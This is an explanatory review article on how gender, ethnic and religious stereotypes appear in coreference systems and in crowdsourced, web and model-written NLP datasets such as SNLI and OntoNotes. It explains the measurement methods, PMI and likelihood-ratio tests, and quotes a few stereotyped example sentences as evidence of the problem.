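# Gender and other social stereotypes in coreference systems and in crowdsourced and web-collected language data

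## Coreference, inference and how the datasets were collected

Coreference resolution is the task of deciding which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. In English, this often involves working out whom "he" or "she" refers to. The task is one of the older problems in natural language processing, the field that builds computer programs for human language. Since the late 2010s, researchers have asked whether coreference programs rely on stereotypes about the jobs men and women do. They have also looked for such stereotypes in the text that language programs learn from. Paid online workers wrote some of that text, and much of the rest comes from news outlets and the web. The people who assembled it had little control over how it portrays women, men, or ethnic and religious groups.

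A well-known riddle requires the same kind of decision. A father and his son are in a car crash, and the father dies. At the hospital, the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's own son. The simplest explanation is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. *When a stereotype dumbfounds* (Morehouse, Kurdi and colleagues, 2022) reports that 82% of a nationally representative sample of Americans did not come up with this answer. In a pilot study, people proposed that the dead father was a priest, or that a kidnapper had raised the boy. Children in an earlier study at Boston University suggested a robot and a ghost. A stepfather or the dead man's husband would also fit, so the 82% is not quite an error rate. Still, changing "son" to "child" more than doubled the share of people who thought of the mother, although the new wording gives no more information about the surgeon.

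To solve the riddle, a reader has to see that "the surgeon" and "the boy's mother" refer to the same person. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) starts with the riddle and shows a program failing in a similar way. In the paper's example sentence, a rule-based program from Stanford University linked "he" and "they" to "the surgeon", but not "she".

### From rules to language models

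The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a news item about Victoria Chen, a finance chief whose pay jumps when she becomes her company's president. The item also refers to Chen as "her", "the 38-year-old" and "she". A coreference program has to group these three expressions with "Victoria Chen" and leave out the company and the pay. The expression a pronoun refers back to, here "Victoria Chen", is its antecedent.

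Several clues help identify a pronoun's antecedent, which tends to be recent, is more often a subject than an object, and usually agrees with the pronoun in number and gender. English pronouns show a person's gender only in the third person singular, and a noun like "surgeon" doesn't show it at all, so anything a program assumes about the gender of surgeons must come from something other than grammar. Coreference mistakes can cause errors in other applications. Spanish often drops the pronoun, and Jurafsky and Martin cite a machine translation of an *El País* article about a female professor that rendered the missing pronoun as "he".

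The earliest coreference programs relied on rules that experts wrote by hand. The Stanford program, from 2011, applies several sets of rules, from most to least reliable. It assigns each expression a gender at the first stage, and all later rules can use that assignment. For nouns, it uses a list that Bergsma and Lin published in 2006, with counts of how often each English noun goes with male and female pronouns in 85 gigabytes of web news. So a program can carry statistics from the web even if it learns nothing from examples.

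Statistical programs replaced the hand-written rules with features, which are small facts about a pronoun and a candidate antecedent, such as the combination of "surgeon" with "she". The programs learned how much weight to give each feature from annotated text. Rudinger and colleagues warn that if an occupation appears only a few times in the training text, and always with "he", the program can become very confident on very little evidence.

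Neural networks, which *The Elephant in the Coreference Room* (2025) dates in this field from 2015, learn their own internal representations of the text. In the design that Jurafsky and Martin describe in detail, the network gives every pair of text spans $i$ and $j$ a score:

$$s(i,j) = m(i) + m(j) + c(i,j)$$

Here $m$ measures how likely a span is to refer to anything, and $c$ measures how well $j$ fits as the antecedent of $i$. The option "no antecedent" has a fixed score of 0. The program picks the highest-scoring candidate, or leaves the expression unlinked if every candidate scores below 0. There is no separate term for gender, so if the network scores "he" higher than "she" for surgeons, that preference is somewhere in the learned functions, where nobody can read it off directly.

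Developers build most recent systems in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train a general language model on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, typically by having it predict missing or upcoming words. This text is called the pretraining corpus. In the second, fine-tuning, they train the model further on a smaller dataset for the specific task. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, uses one such system, Maverick, whose developers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the hand-annotated coreference corpus OntoNotes. A stereotype in such a system could come from either the pretraining corpus or the fine-tuning dataset.

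Researchers can also ask a language model directly what a pronoun refers to, instead of using a specialised coreference program. One of Porada's prompts gives the model the sentence "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen", with the pronoun in bold, and asks what "it" refers to. The candidate to which the model assigns the highest probability is taken as its answer. Models with up to 70 billion parameters did well on hand-built puzzles, but Maverick was more accurate on certain pronouns from ordinary text. Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, compared ten systems on 27 datasets in 19 languages. Four of the ten relied on large language models, but the more traditional designs still performed better.

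### Premises and hypotheses

Some of the evidence about stereotypes in datasets comes from a different task, natural language inference (NLI). In NLI, a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral).

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built the best-known dataset for the task, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), and described it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). Their instructions to the hypothesis writers use a single premise, the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

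- "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true if the caption is, so the label is entailment.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so the label is neutral.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" is definitely false, since the dogs can't be running and sitting at once. The label is contradiction.

The neutral sentence requires the most invention, because the writer has to add something plausible that the caption doesn't mention, such as puppies or a stick. This is harmless when the caption is about dogs, but the writer can fall back on stereotypes when it describes a woman at a table or a group of Muslim worshippers.

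### Writing text to order and gathering it

SNLI was crowdsourced, meaning that researchers split the job into small tasks and paid many people online to do them. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform contributed to its 570,152 sentence pairs. The workers saw a caption without its photo, so they had to rely on the text and what they knew about the world. The captions came from an earlier crowdsourcing project. MNLI, a later and more varied dataset, used much the same procedure with premises from nine sources, according to *Lost in Inference* (2024).

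Bowman and colleagues checked about a tenth of the pairs by having four more workers label each one without knowing the writer's choice. In 98% of these cases, at least three of the five labels agreed. But this only checked the labels, so a demeaning guess about the people in a photo would pass if it was labeled "neutral", which is the correct label for a guess.

In *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) distinguish two ways stereotypes could get into such a dataset. Caption bias is already in the premises, because of how people described the photos or which photos were available. Elicitation bias enters when workers have to invent text from very little context. The distinction is useful because researchers who collect data this way could expect different sentences if they changed the instructions or showed workers the photo.

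Researchers who gather existing text don't have that option. OntoNotes, the usual training corpus for coreference systems, contains about a million words of English from newswire, magazines, broadcasts, web pages and recorded conversations. Annotators marked which expressions refer to the same thing, but reporters and editors had decided years earlier, for their own reasons, who appeared in the news and in what role. Pretraining corpora also consist of gathered text, on a far larger scale. Davani, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations*, note that crowdsourced data reflect who took part and when, while web crawls cover more viewpoints and a longer stretch of time. That breadth doesn't protect against stereotypes, because news articles and social media also spread the ones their writers hold.

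### Stereotype, imbalance and association

In *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing*, Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever (2025) define a stereotype as a recurring association, social in origin, that assigns fixed traits to individuals because of the group they belong to. Their examples include the beliefs that women are naturally bad drivers and that Asian people are good at math, so a stereotype can be flattering.

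Beliefs are hard to count in a corpus, so researchers usually count one of two simpler things, imbalance or association. Imbalance means that the text mentions one group less than another. Association means that it links a group to certain roles or qualities more than it links other groups to them. *CLEVA* (2023), a platform for evaluating Chinese language models, scores the two separately. It measures how unevenly words for different groups occur overall, and how unevenly they occur alongside particular adjectives and professions.

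An invented example shows how the two come apart. Take two corpora of 1,000 sentences, each sentence about one person.

| | Sentences about men | Sentences about women | Male doctors | Female doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 900 | 100 | 90 (10% of men) | 10 (10% of women) |
| Corpus B | 500 | 500 | 90 (18% of men) | 10 (2% of women) |

If nine out of ten doctors in a corpus are men, the corpus may contain nine times as many men as women, with both equally likely to be doctors, or it may contain equal numbers of each, with men nine times as likely to be doctors. A program that only registers how often "doctor" goes with "he" would learn the same thing in either case. Real figures have this ambiguity too. In Bergsma and Lin's list, 9.2% of the mentions of "doctor" are female, and that number can't be interpreted without knowing how rare women are in the same news text overall.

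Even a clear association need not be a stereotype. Davani and colleagues give the example of French kings in the 1600s, who were in fact white. Surgeons are a harder case. Morehouse and colleagues report that 80% of surgeons in the United States are men, so a corpus with the same share of male surgeons would match the workforce. The problem arises when a reader or a program treats a particular surgeon as a man against the evidence of the text, as people do with the riddle even though the father is already dead. Davani and colleagues also count the people who hold a stereotype, and the setting in which they hold it, among its components. Word counts include neither, so someone has to add that information.

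### Three questions

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the stereotype is in the data, whether the system behaves in line with it, and whether the data caused that behaviour.

Counting words in a corpus can answer the question about data, and Rudinger, May and Van Durme took this approach in their 2017 study. They measured which words workers tended to write in the hypothesis when the premise mentioned, say, a woman or an Asian man, and found stereotypes of several sorts, most clearly about gender. They ran no inference system, so that the result would not depend on any one model. They expected systems to pick up these stereotypes but did not test this. They also measured only association, and described counting how often each group appears as a separate, complementary study.

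The 2018 study by Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues can easily be mistaken for the SNLI study, which has the same first and last authors, but it tests coreference systems and has nothing to do with SNLI. The researchers gave three systems the Winogender schemas, sentences in which only the pronoun changes, and recorded whether the systems' answers changed with it. Two of the systems date from 2011 and 2013, before SNLI existed, so they cannot have learned anything from it. Tests on naturally occurring sentences also examine how systems behave, and are more realistic but less controlled. Experiments with human readers add a point of comparison, since people may have trouble with the same sentences. Rudinger and colleagues caution that a system that fails their test is biased, but one that passes may still be biased in ways the sentences don't test.

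The cause of these biases is the hardest thing to establish. In the 2018 study, the systems' preferences correlated with the gender counts in web news, which fits the idea that they came from text. But the preferences also correlated with actual employment figures, which themselves correlate with the news counts. A coreference system can also pick up gender information from its annotated training text, a noun list or pretrained word representations, and a correlation doesn't show which of these mattered. A direct test is to change the data, keep everything else the same and retrain the system. If its bias then shrinks, the original text was at least part of the cause. Jurafsky and Martin describe a similar experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who added a copy of OntoNotes with male and female references swapped and retrained coreference systems on the combined text. Researchers can also measure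 bias after pretraining and again after fine-tuning, which helps locate the stage at which it appears. But this comparison is weaker evidence about cause than retraining on edited text, because the two stages differ in much more than their stereotypes.

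## Word associations in crowdsourced sentences

Nearly every sentence pair in SNLI was written by two paid workers. The first captioned a Flickr photo, and the second used only that caption, which became the premise, to write the hypothesis. Caption bias comes from the first worker or the choice of photos, and elicitation bias comes from the second worker. Rudinger and colleagues (2017) were mainly interested in elicitation bias, which depends on the instructions that the makers of an NLI dataset choose.

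### What the captions already contained

The captions come from Flickr30k, a collection of more than 30,000 photos with five crowdsourced captions each. The team behind an earlier, smaller version assumed that workers who knew nothing about a photo's background would describe only what they could see. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) shows that this was too optimistic, using a photo of a young blond woman and a bald man with crossed arms who are looking at each other. Only one of the photo's five captions describes just what is visible. Two say that the woman's boss is scolding or criticising her, and one of these also comments on her looks. Another describes a manager discussing job performance with an employee, and the last describes employees talking about work. The photo doesn't show who is in charge, so the workers who called the man the boss were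 making an assumption.

Van Miltenburg sorts such guesses into six kinds: guesses about activities, events, goals, relationships, ethnicity, and jobs or status. Many are harmless, like the assumption that people sitting in a gym are watching a game. Others are less harmless, as when workers called many dark-skinned people African American whether or not the photo came from the United States.

Expectations also affect what people mention. Van Miltenburg sorted by hand the 697 photos whose captions contain the word "baby". The captions mentioned ethnicity for 4 of the 36 Black babies and 3 of the 66 Asian babies, but only 5 of the 504 white ones. These counts are very small, but COCO, another large set of captioned photos, has the same pattern. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) reports that COCO workers used a racial description for 0.54% of the people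 who appear to be Black and 0.03% of those who appear to be white. About a quarter of the captions that called someone white also mentioned a person of another race.

Ethnic groups are hard to compare in SNLI because the premises rarely mention that a person is white. A search for "white woman" will miss almost all the white women in the photos and return an unusual few whose race a worker chose to mention. Gender is easier to compare because people who describe a photo in English usually write "man" or "woman" anyway.

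### Pairing premise words with hypothesis words

To look for elicitation bias, Rudinger and colleagues paired each word in a premise with each word in its hypothesis. For example, the premise "Two women talk" and the hypothesis "They are gossiping" make nine pairs, including "women" with "gossiping". If many photos show women in kitchens, "woman" and "kitchen" will often occur together in the captions used as premises, but this method doesn't count pairs within a premise.

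The separation is imperfect because workers were responding to the caption. If the caption describes a woman cooking, a worker may write that she is making food, and the count then links "woman" to "food" although the food was already in the photo. The code that Rudinger and May released for the study can optionally skip hypothesis words that also appear in the premise, which removes copied words but not paraphrases. A stricter test would compare what workers write for two versions of the same caption, one with "woman" and one with "man". That would have required new data, and the 2017 study used the finished corpus.

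The researchers ranked the pairs by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w_1,w_2)=\ln\frac{P(w_1,w_2)}{P(w_1)\,P(w_2)}$$

Here $P(w_1,w_2)$ is the share of word pairs that have $w_1$ in the premise and $w_2$ in the hypothesis. $P(w_1)$ is the share that have $w_1$ in the premise, and $P(w_2)$ is the share that have $w_2$ in the hypothesis. A PMI of 0 means that the two words occur together as often as expected by chance.

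In an invented corpus of 5,000,000 word pairs, the premise word is "women" in 50,000 pairs, the hypothesis word is "gossip" in 40, and 10 pairs have both. Since "women" is the premise word in 1% of all pairs, the expected number of "gossip" pairs with "women" by chance is 1% of 40, or 0.4. The actual number is 25 times the expected number, so the PMI is ln 25, or about 3.2.

Now suppose that "gossip" occurs only 20 times in the same corpus, 5 of them with "women". Chance predicts 0.2, the ratio is again 25, and the PMI is the same, although there is half as much evidence. PMI measures how strong an association is but not how sure anyone can be of it. For that, Rudinger and colleagues used a likelihood-ratio test, which compares the observed counts $O$ with the counts $E$ expected if the two words were independent:

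$$G = 2\sum O\,\ln\frac{O}{E}$$

The sum covers all four combinations of having or lacking each word. In the example with 10 joint occurrences, they are:

| Word pairs | Observed | Expected | O × ln(O/E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "women" with "gossip" | 10 | 0.4 | 32.2 |
| "women" with another word | 49,990 | 49,999.6 | −9.6 |
| Another word with "gossip" | 30 | 39.6 | −8.3 |
| Neither word | 4,949,970 | 4,949,960.4 | 9.6 |

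The last column adds up to about 24, so the statistic is about 48. With 5 joint occurrences out of 20, it falls to about 24. The first row also shows how the two measures are related, since its last entry is the joint count multiplied by the PMI. (The formula printed in the 2017 paper has sums where it needs products. Rudinger and May note the error and confirm that the code and the results used the correct version.)

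A single joint occurrence out of 4 would also give a PMI of 3.2, and one odd sentence could produce it. Rudinger and colleagues therefore left out pairs with fewer than five joint occurrences. This cutoff has limited effect because all five could come from the same photo, since each photo has five captions and each caption can have several hypotheses. The likelihood-ratio test has a similar weakness because it treats every word pair as a separate observation.

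Running so many tests also means that some will look significant by chance. The researchers corrected for this with the Holm-Bonferroni method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With $m$ tests and an accepted error rate of $\alpha$, the smallest p-value has to be below $\alpha/m$, the next below $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of even one false positive across all the tests below $\alpha$. If the invented corpus required 100,000 tests at a rate of 0.01, the smallest p-value would have to be below one in ten million. The example with 10 joint occurrences has a p-value of about five in a trillion and would pass easily. The example with 5 has a p-value of about one in a million and would almost certainly fail, though it would be convincing in a single test.

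### Results by gender, age and ethnicity

For premises with "women", the five top-ranked hypothesis words were "actresses", "husbands", "gossip" and two misspellings of "women". All five passed the test, "actresses" at the 0.01 level and the others at 0.001. The top five for "woman" were "hairdresser", "fairground", "grieving", "receptionist" and "widow", but only "hairdresser" passed. The top five for "man" were rock climbing, filming, armbands, a misspelling of "tattoos", and "gent", and none passed. "Supervisors" and "contractors" ranked high for "men" but did not pass either. The evidence is therefore stronger for stereotypes about women than for stereotypes about men.

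Rudinger and colleagues also ran the analysis separately for each label. The table gives the top-ten words that passed the test, leaving out other words for women or men such as "ladies" and "guys".

| Label | Premise has "women" | Premise has "men" |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | scarves, smile | cowboys, workers, computers |
| Neutral | actresses, gossip, gossiping, husbands, nuns, bridesmaids | thieves, reminisce, engineers |
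| Contradiction | bikinis, dresses, men | motel |

The researchers read these words as signs of familiar stereotypes that women are talkative, that their looks matter and that their relationships to men define them, while men do physical or technical work. They found the stereotypes especially strong in the neutral hypotheses, and suggest that this is because workers have the most freedom when they write something that only might be true. This explanation is plausible and fits the table. An entailed sentence has to stay close to the caption, so "scarves" may just describe women who were wearing scarves. But a caption rarely establishes that women are gossiping or have husbands, so those words are more likely to come from the worker. The researchers didn't test the explanation directly, for example by giving workers the photos.

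Rudinger and colleagues point out that a stereotyped hypothesis poses a risk even when it is labeled neutral, which means only that it may or may not be true. A system could instead take "neutral" to mean that the hypothesis is as likely to be true as false, even when it is a demeaning guess about a person.

Contradictions are harder to interpret because workers wrote them to be false. "Gossip" is also in the top ten for "men", but only among the contradictions, where "politics" is in the top ten for "women". Neither association passed the test. A worker who wrote that the men in a photo were gossiping may have thought men were unlikely to gossip, or may just have needed an activity that didn't match the caption.

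Gender stereotypes extended to children. "Girls" was associated with cheerleading, gymnasts, ballerinas and jump ropes, and "boys" with fighting and play. There was less evidence of stereotyping by age alone. Words associated with "old woman" included "knits" and "grandmother", and those for "old man" included "grandpa", but the top word for "old man" was "ferret". That association was significant at the 0.001 level, but it more likely reflects a few photos of a man with a ferret than a belief about old men.

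Ethnicity and nationality also gave weaker results than gender. The words for "Asian man" included "shrimp", "rice" and "cooks", and "Indian woman" went with "cooking". An outdated and offensive word for Asian people ranked high for "Asian". But many of the top words were names of other groups, such as "white" and "black" for "African American". Rudinger and colleagues trace this to a shortcut for writing contradictions, in which workers replaced an ethnicity mentioned in the caption with a different one. A high PMI between two ethnic labels is therefore very weak evidence of what workers believed.

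The stereotypes in some sentences are clear without statistics. Given a caption about Muslim worshippers walking towards Mecca, a worker who had to write something that might be true wrote that they are terrorists. Given a caption about an African American man looking at meat hanging outside a building, a worker who had to write something false wrote that a black man is in jail. Both sentences went into a corpus that people use to train language systems. Other examples contain slurs. A reviewer of the paper suggested that some workers may have thought a contradiction should be outrageous. The paper gives six examples of this kind, which don't show how common such sentences are.

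The choice of search words also limits the results. Rudinger and colleagues started from the categories in US anti-discrimination law, including religion and disability, and picked words for people in each. They put their code and search words online but, for space reasons, printed only some of the lists that showed harmful stereotypes, so readers can't tell from the published tables how typical those lists are. They also warn that stereotypes about smaller groups may be missing because the groups appear too rarely to count. Each list covers only one group at a time. For example, "gossip" has a high PMI with "women", but the researchers did not test whether its PMI with "men" is significantly lower. They also did not establish what inference models learn from SNLI.

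### Annotation artifacts

Workers who write the same kinds of sentence again and again develop habits, such as replacing one ethnic label with another. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, call the resulting patterns annotation artifacts and suspect that the way researchers frame the task contributes a lot to them. In one of their examples from SNLI, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on the dock, the neutral one is that the woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money for them. Someone who had never seen the premise could guess all three labels, because the entailed sentence is vague, the neutral one adds a purpose, and the contradiction contains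 "not".

To measure how much such clues reveal about the label, researchers train a classifier on the hypotheses alone. An NLI label describes the relation between two sentences, so a classifier that sees only one of them should do little better than guessing. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues tried this on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). On SNLI, their classifier was right 69% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On the more varied MNLI, it reached about 55%, against a baseline of about 35%. Only these two datasets had hypotheses that people had written from scratch, and they showed the largest relative gains. On some of the others, the classifier did no better than the baseline.

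Single words often predict the label. In SNLI, 88% of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" and all of those containing "Nobody" are contradictions. Poliak and colleagues explain that Flickr photos mostly show people doing something, so the quickest way to contradict a caption is to say that the people are sleeping.

An artifact connects a word with a label. "Sleeping", for example, helps a system guess the label but has no link to women or men. A stereotype connects a word with a social group. Artifacts do harm by letting a system score well without comparing the two sentences, whereas stereotypes can lead it to wrong conclusions about people. A sentence can involve both. The one about the bamboo seller who provides for her family illustrates the habit of adding a purpose, and it would also be part of a stereotype if workers gave family reasons for women more often than for men.

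### The same instructions for language models

Language models are cheaper and faster than crowdworkers, and researchers now also use them to write datasets. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) tests whether this avoids the problems in SNLI by giving four models almost the same instructions that the SNLI workers received. Each model wrote hypotheses for about a third of the training premises, producing 133,629 training pairs. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each model by hand and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, 90% of Llama 2's and 84% of Mistral's, compared with 93% for SNLI. They dropped the fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

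The artifacts were worse in the three model-written datasets than in the human-written SNLI. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses was right 72% of the time on SNLI and between 86% and 96% on the model-written datasets. The models often repeated phrases. "Swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set GPT-4 wrote, which has only about 44,500 contradictions, and Mistral used "sitting on a bench" similarly often. A classifier trained on SNLI did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on SNLI's (72%), which suggests that GPT-4 uses some of the same shortcuts as people, but more consistently.

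Part of the difference may come from the set-up. Many people wrote SNLI, and an FAQ warned them against reusing the same sentence. The models were given one premise at a time, without this advice, so they had no record of their earlier sentences, hundreds of which put people in a pool. Proebsting and Poliak also used only one prompt and didn't filter the results, though many makers of such datasets do.

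For stereotypes, they used PMI again, with a lower cutoff of three joint occurrences. They first counted words that occur together within one hypothesis, which shows what a model writes when it mentions a woman or a man. GPT-4's words for "woman" included "oven", "baking", "cookies", "bikini" and "heels", and Mistral's included "cradling" and "baby". "Men" was associated with football and basketball in all three datasets, and with boxing and fighting in Mistral's. This measure differs from the one in the 2017 study, and it doesn't separate the labels, so some of GPT-4's associations between women and baking may come from sentences the model wrote to be false.

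Proebsting and Poliak then paired premise words with hypothesis words, as Rudinger and colleagues had done. When the premise mentioned men, all three models tended to write about workers and soldiers in the neutral hypotheses, and both words passed the significance test for each model. The neutral results for "women" were weaker. "Shopping", "vegetables" and "restaurant" appear in the lists, but only other words for women passed. Some associations went against the stereotype. Llama 2 and Mistral linked "woman" to "scientist" in entailed hypotheses, although these links weren't significant. In contradictions, GPT-4 linked "women" to "suits" and "men", possibly because it treated business clothes as something women don't wear, or because it often swapped the gender.

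The human data in this study also show that such lists are unstable. For comparison, Proebsting and Poliak used a smaller sample of the same corpus, SNLI, with a different cutoff. The top five neutral words for "women" in that sample were "woman", "party", "a", "group" and "tall". The list does not include "gossip" or "husbands", the clearest findings of 2017. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than any particular word.

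The results for race were unclear. For most ethnic groups, the top words in both the human and model-written data were "is", "the" and "a". Proebsting and Poliak suggest that this may be because the models mentioned race much less often than the SNLI workers did. A model that rarely mentions race has fewer chances to write a racial stereotype, but any stereotypes it does write are also harder to detect by counting words. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities.

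### Changing only the child's gender

SNLI lacks a comparison in which only the gender in the request changes, but this is easy to run with a language model. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories for a daughter or a son. They varied the storyteller and the family's country of origin in the same way for both children, and analysed 62,873 stories. The stories are not a training dataset, but they show what models add when a prompt leaves almost everything open, much as a neutral hypothesis does.

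The researchers counted words from existing dictionaries and took the logarithm of their rate in stories for sons divided by their rate in stories for daughters. This compares the two groups directly, unlike a list of top words for one group. For a single word, it equals the word's PMI with "son" minus its PMI with "daughter". Words about agency, such as taking action and being assertive, were 8.5% more frequent in stories for sons, while words about warmth and relationships were 6.7% less frequent. For all 15 models with enough valid stories, the balance shifted toward agency in stories for sons, and for 14 of them the shift remained significant after a Holm correction.

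These differences in wording are modest, and readers may not notice all of them. Three reviewers compared 50 matched pairs of stories. Their judgments of warmth agreed fairly well with the word counts (a correlation of 0.67), but for agency the correlation was only 0.25, and the data were compatible with no relation. Career words were 112% more frequent in stories for sons, but they were rare, occurring only 320 times in the whole collection. The 2017 study of SNLI had no comparable check on whether readers would see stereotypes where the word counts indicated them.

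### Model-written text as training data

Model-written text becomes more of a concern when developers train other models on it. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) cites a culture-specific model for which synthetic text made up more than half of the fine-tuning data. Developers don't always check synthetic data for stereotypes before releasing it. *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates the quality and diversity of CommonSyn, a synthetic dataset for commonsense reasoning, but leaves social bias to future work and asks users to apply their own filters.

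Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied what happens when a model is repeatedly trained on its own writing. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies, evenly divided among 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies and trained it on them, repeating this for five rounds. After each round, they had it identify real people's professions from their biographies and measured how much its accuracy differed between women and men.

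When each synthetic biography began with the opening words of a real one, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over the five rounds. When the model instead saw three complete biographies as examples, the score rose to 18.8 in the second round but was back at 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model had lost much of its general ability and did about as well as guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Proskurina and colleagues stress that after one round the gap had already widened in both versions, while the MMLU scores had barely moved. A developer who watched only general performance could have missed the increase in bias.

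Word counts in training data don't always predict what a model will do. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) examined the roughly 2.1 million instructions and responses used to fine-tune OLMo 3, a model whose training data are public. Female nouns and pronouns were 7.7% more frequent than male ones, but most mentions of the 15 occupations studied were male. After fine-tuning, the model more often assigned female gender to workers whose gender was unstated. The surplus of female words is too small to explain this change, and the occupation counts would predict the opposite. The occupation counts are less certain than the word counts because an NLI classifier assigned the gender of each mention, and any stereotypes it had learned about carpenters or nurses would have affected the result.

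## Gender counts in news and web text

Reporters and web authors had no instructions like those the SNLI workers received, so any skew in their text comes from whom they chose to write about, how they described those people, and which texts corpus builders kept.

### Men and women in OntoNotes

In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) examined the coreference corpus OntoNotes 5.0. Of the entities (the people or things a text refers to) with at least one mention headed by a gendered pronoun such as "he" or "she", over 80% were male. The phrase "his mother" didn't count as a male mention, because its grammatical head is "mother".

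The researchers also checked the mentions against a list of more than 900 job titles. Male mentions were more than twice as likely as female ones to contain a job title. Both patterns held across the genres in the corpus, so newspaper articles alone don't explain them.

The first figure measures imbalance and the second measures association, and their effects multiply. If a text mentions men four times as often as women, and each mention of a man is twice as likely to include a job title, the text contains eight mentions of men with titles for every one of a woman with a title. The imbalance also makes bias harder to test. Zhao and colleagues considered evaluating systems on the OntoNotes documents that mention more women, but there were too few.

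A more recent count of news text is less lopsided. In the 10,019 texts from 2023 that *Fair Play in the Newsroom* (2025) covers, men account for 61.5% of mentions by name, 60.5% of mentions by pronoun and 62% of direct quotes. The difference doesn't show that the news has become more balanced, because the texts come from a different collection and the study counted mentions, while the OntoNotes figure counts entities.

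### A gender for three million nouns

Older coreference programs also relied on the list of nouns that Bergsma and Lin (2006) extracted from 85 gigabytes of web news published over one year (*Bootstrapping Path-Based Pronoun Resolution*). Nobody had marked what the pronouns in these articles referred to, so Bergsma and Lin first needed a way to guess.

They used grammar. In "John needs his friend", "his" probably refers to John, but in "John needs his support" it probably refers to someone else. A program can learn this from sentences that have a pronoun in both positions. "He needs his friend" is a common kind of sentence, while "he needs his support" is rare compared with "they need his support". Bergsma and Lin called the chain of grammatical links between the two positions a path, and scored each path $p$ as follows:

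$$C(p)=\frac{N_S(p)}{N_S(p)+N_D(p)}$$

$N_S$ is the number of times the path connects two pronouns from the same group, such as "he" and "his", and $N_D$ is the number of times it connects pronouns from different groups, such as "they" and "his". A high score means the two ends usually refer to the same person or thing.

Next, they collected cases where a high-scoring path connected a noun to a pronoun. A path between "doctor" and "her" counted as one female doctor. They used these first gender estimates to rescore the paths, this time with nouns at one end, and then repeated the gender count with the better paths. The result covers more than three million nouns and gives the share of masculine, feminine, neuter and plural uses for each. "President", for example, is 94.1% masculine and 3.0% feminine.

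The method mistakenly classifies "wife" as masculine 9.9% of the time, about as often as it classifies "doctor" as feminine (9.2%). A small masculine or feminine share for a single noun could therefore be partly error, so the pattern across many nouns is better evidence.

In 2018, Rudinger and colleagues compared the list with the share of women in each occupation in 2015, as reported by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The correlation was 0.67, so occupations with more women in real life also tend to have more women in the news. But a high correlation doesn't rule out underrepresentation, since it would be perfect even if the share of women in the news were half the real share in every occupation. Rudinger and colleagues did find that for most occupations, women's share in the list was well below their share of the workforce. Women were 38% of physicians in the 2017 figures that Zhao and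 colleagues used, about four times the share of female doctors in the list.

Part of the gap may come from who gets into the news. Reporters write more about heads of hospitals than about ordinary doctors, and if men hold more of the senior posts, women will make up a smaller share of the doctors in the text than in the profession. The list can't separate this effect from a tendency to overlook women of equal rank.

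### Pronouns in pretraining corpora

Pretraining corpora are too large for detailed annotation, so developers who audited them in the early 2020s mostly counted words. *Llama 2* (2023) reports such counts for the English training text of Meta's model. Among documents containing any form of "he", "she" or "they", 50.7% contained a form of "he" and 28.5% a form of "she". *ROBBIE* (2023) compares several public datasets and finds that "he" is generally more common than "she". It also cites the figures for PaLM, a Google model from 2022.

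| Text | Unit counted | Male to female |
|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes 5.0 | Entities | More than 4 to 1 |
| HackerNews | Documents | 3.8 to 1 |
| PaLM training data | Documents | 2.1 to 1 |
| Llama 2 training data | Documents | 1.8 to 1 |
| News texts from 2023 | Pronoun mentions | 1.5 to 1 |

These ratios are only roughly comparable. A document with a hundred uses of "he" and one of "she" adds one to both the "he" and "she" totals in a document count, which can therefore miss a large imbalance within long documents.

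The choice of which words to count matters even more. In the Llama 2 data, 50.0% of the documents with a term for gender or sex contain "female" and 39.1% contain "male", the reverse of the pattern for pronouns. Meta's developers suggest that this reflects markedness, the habit of naming only the feature that seems unusual. A writer may specify "a female surgeon" but leave a male surgeon's gender unstated, much as the Flickr captioners rarely mentioned that a baby was white. A high count for a group's name can therefore mean that writers treat the group as an exception.

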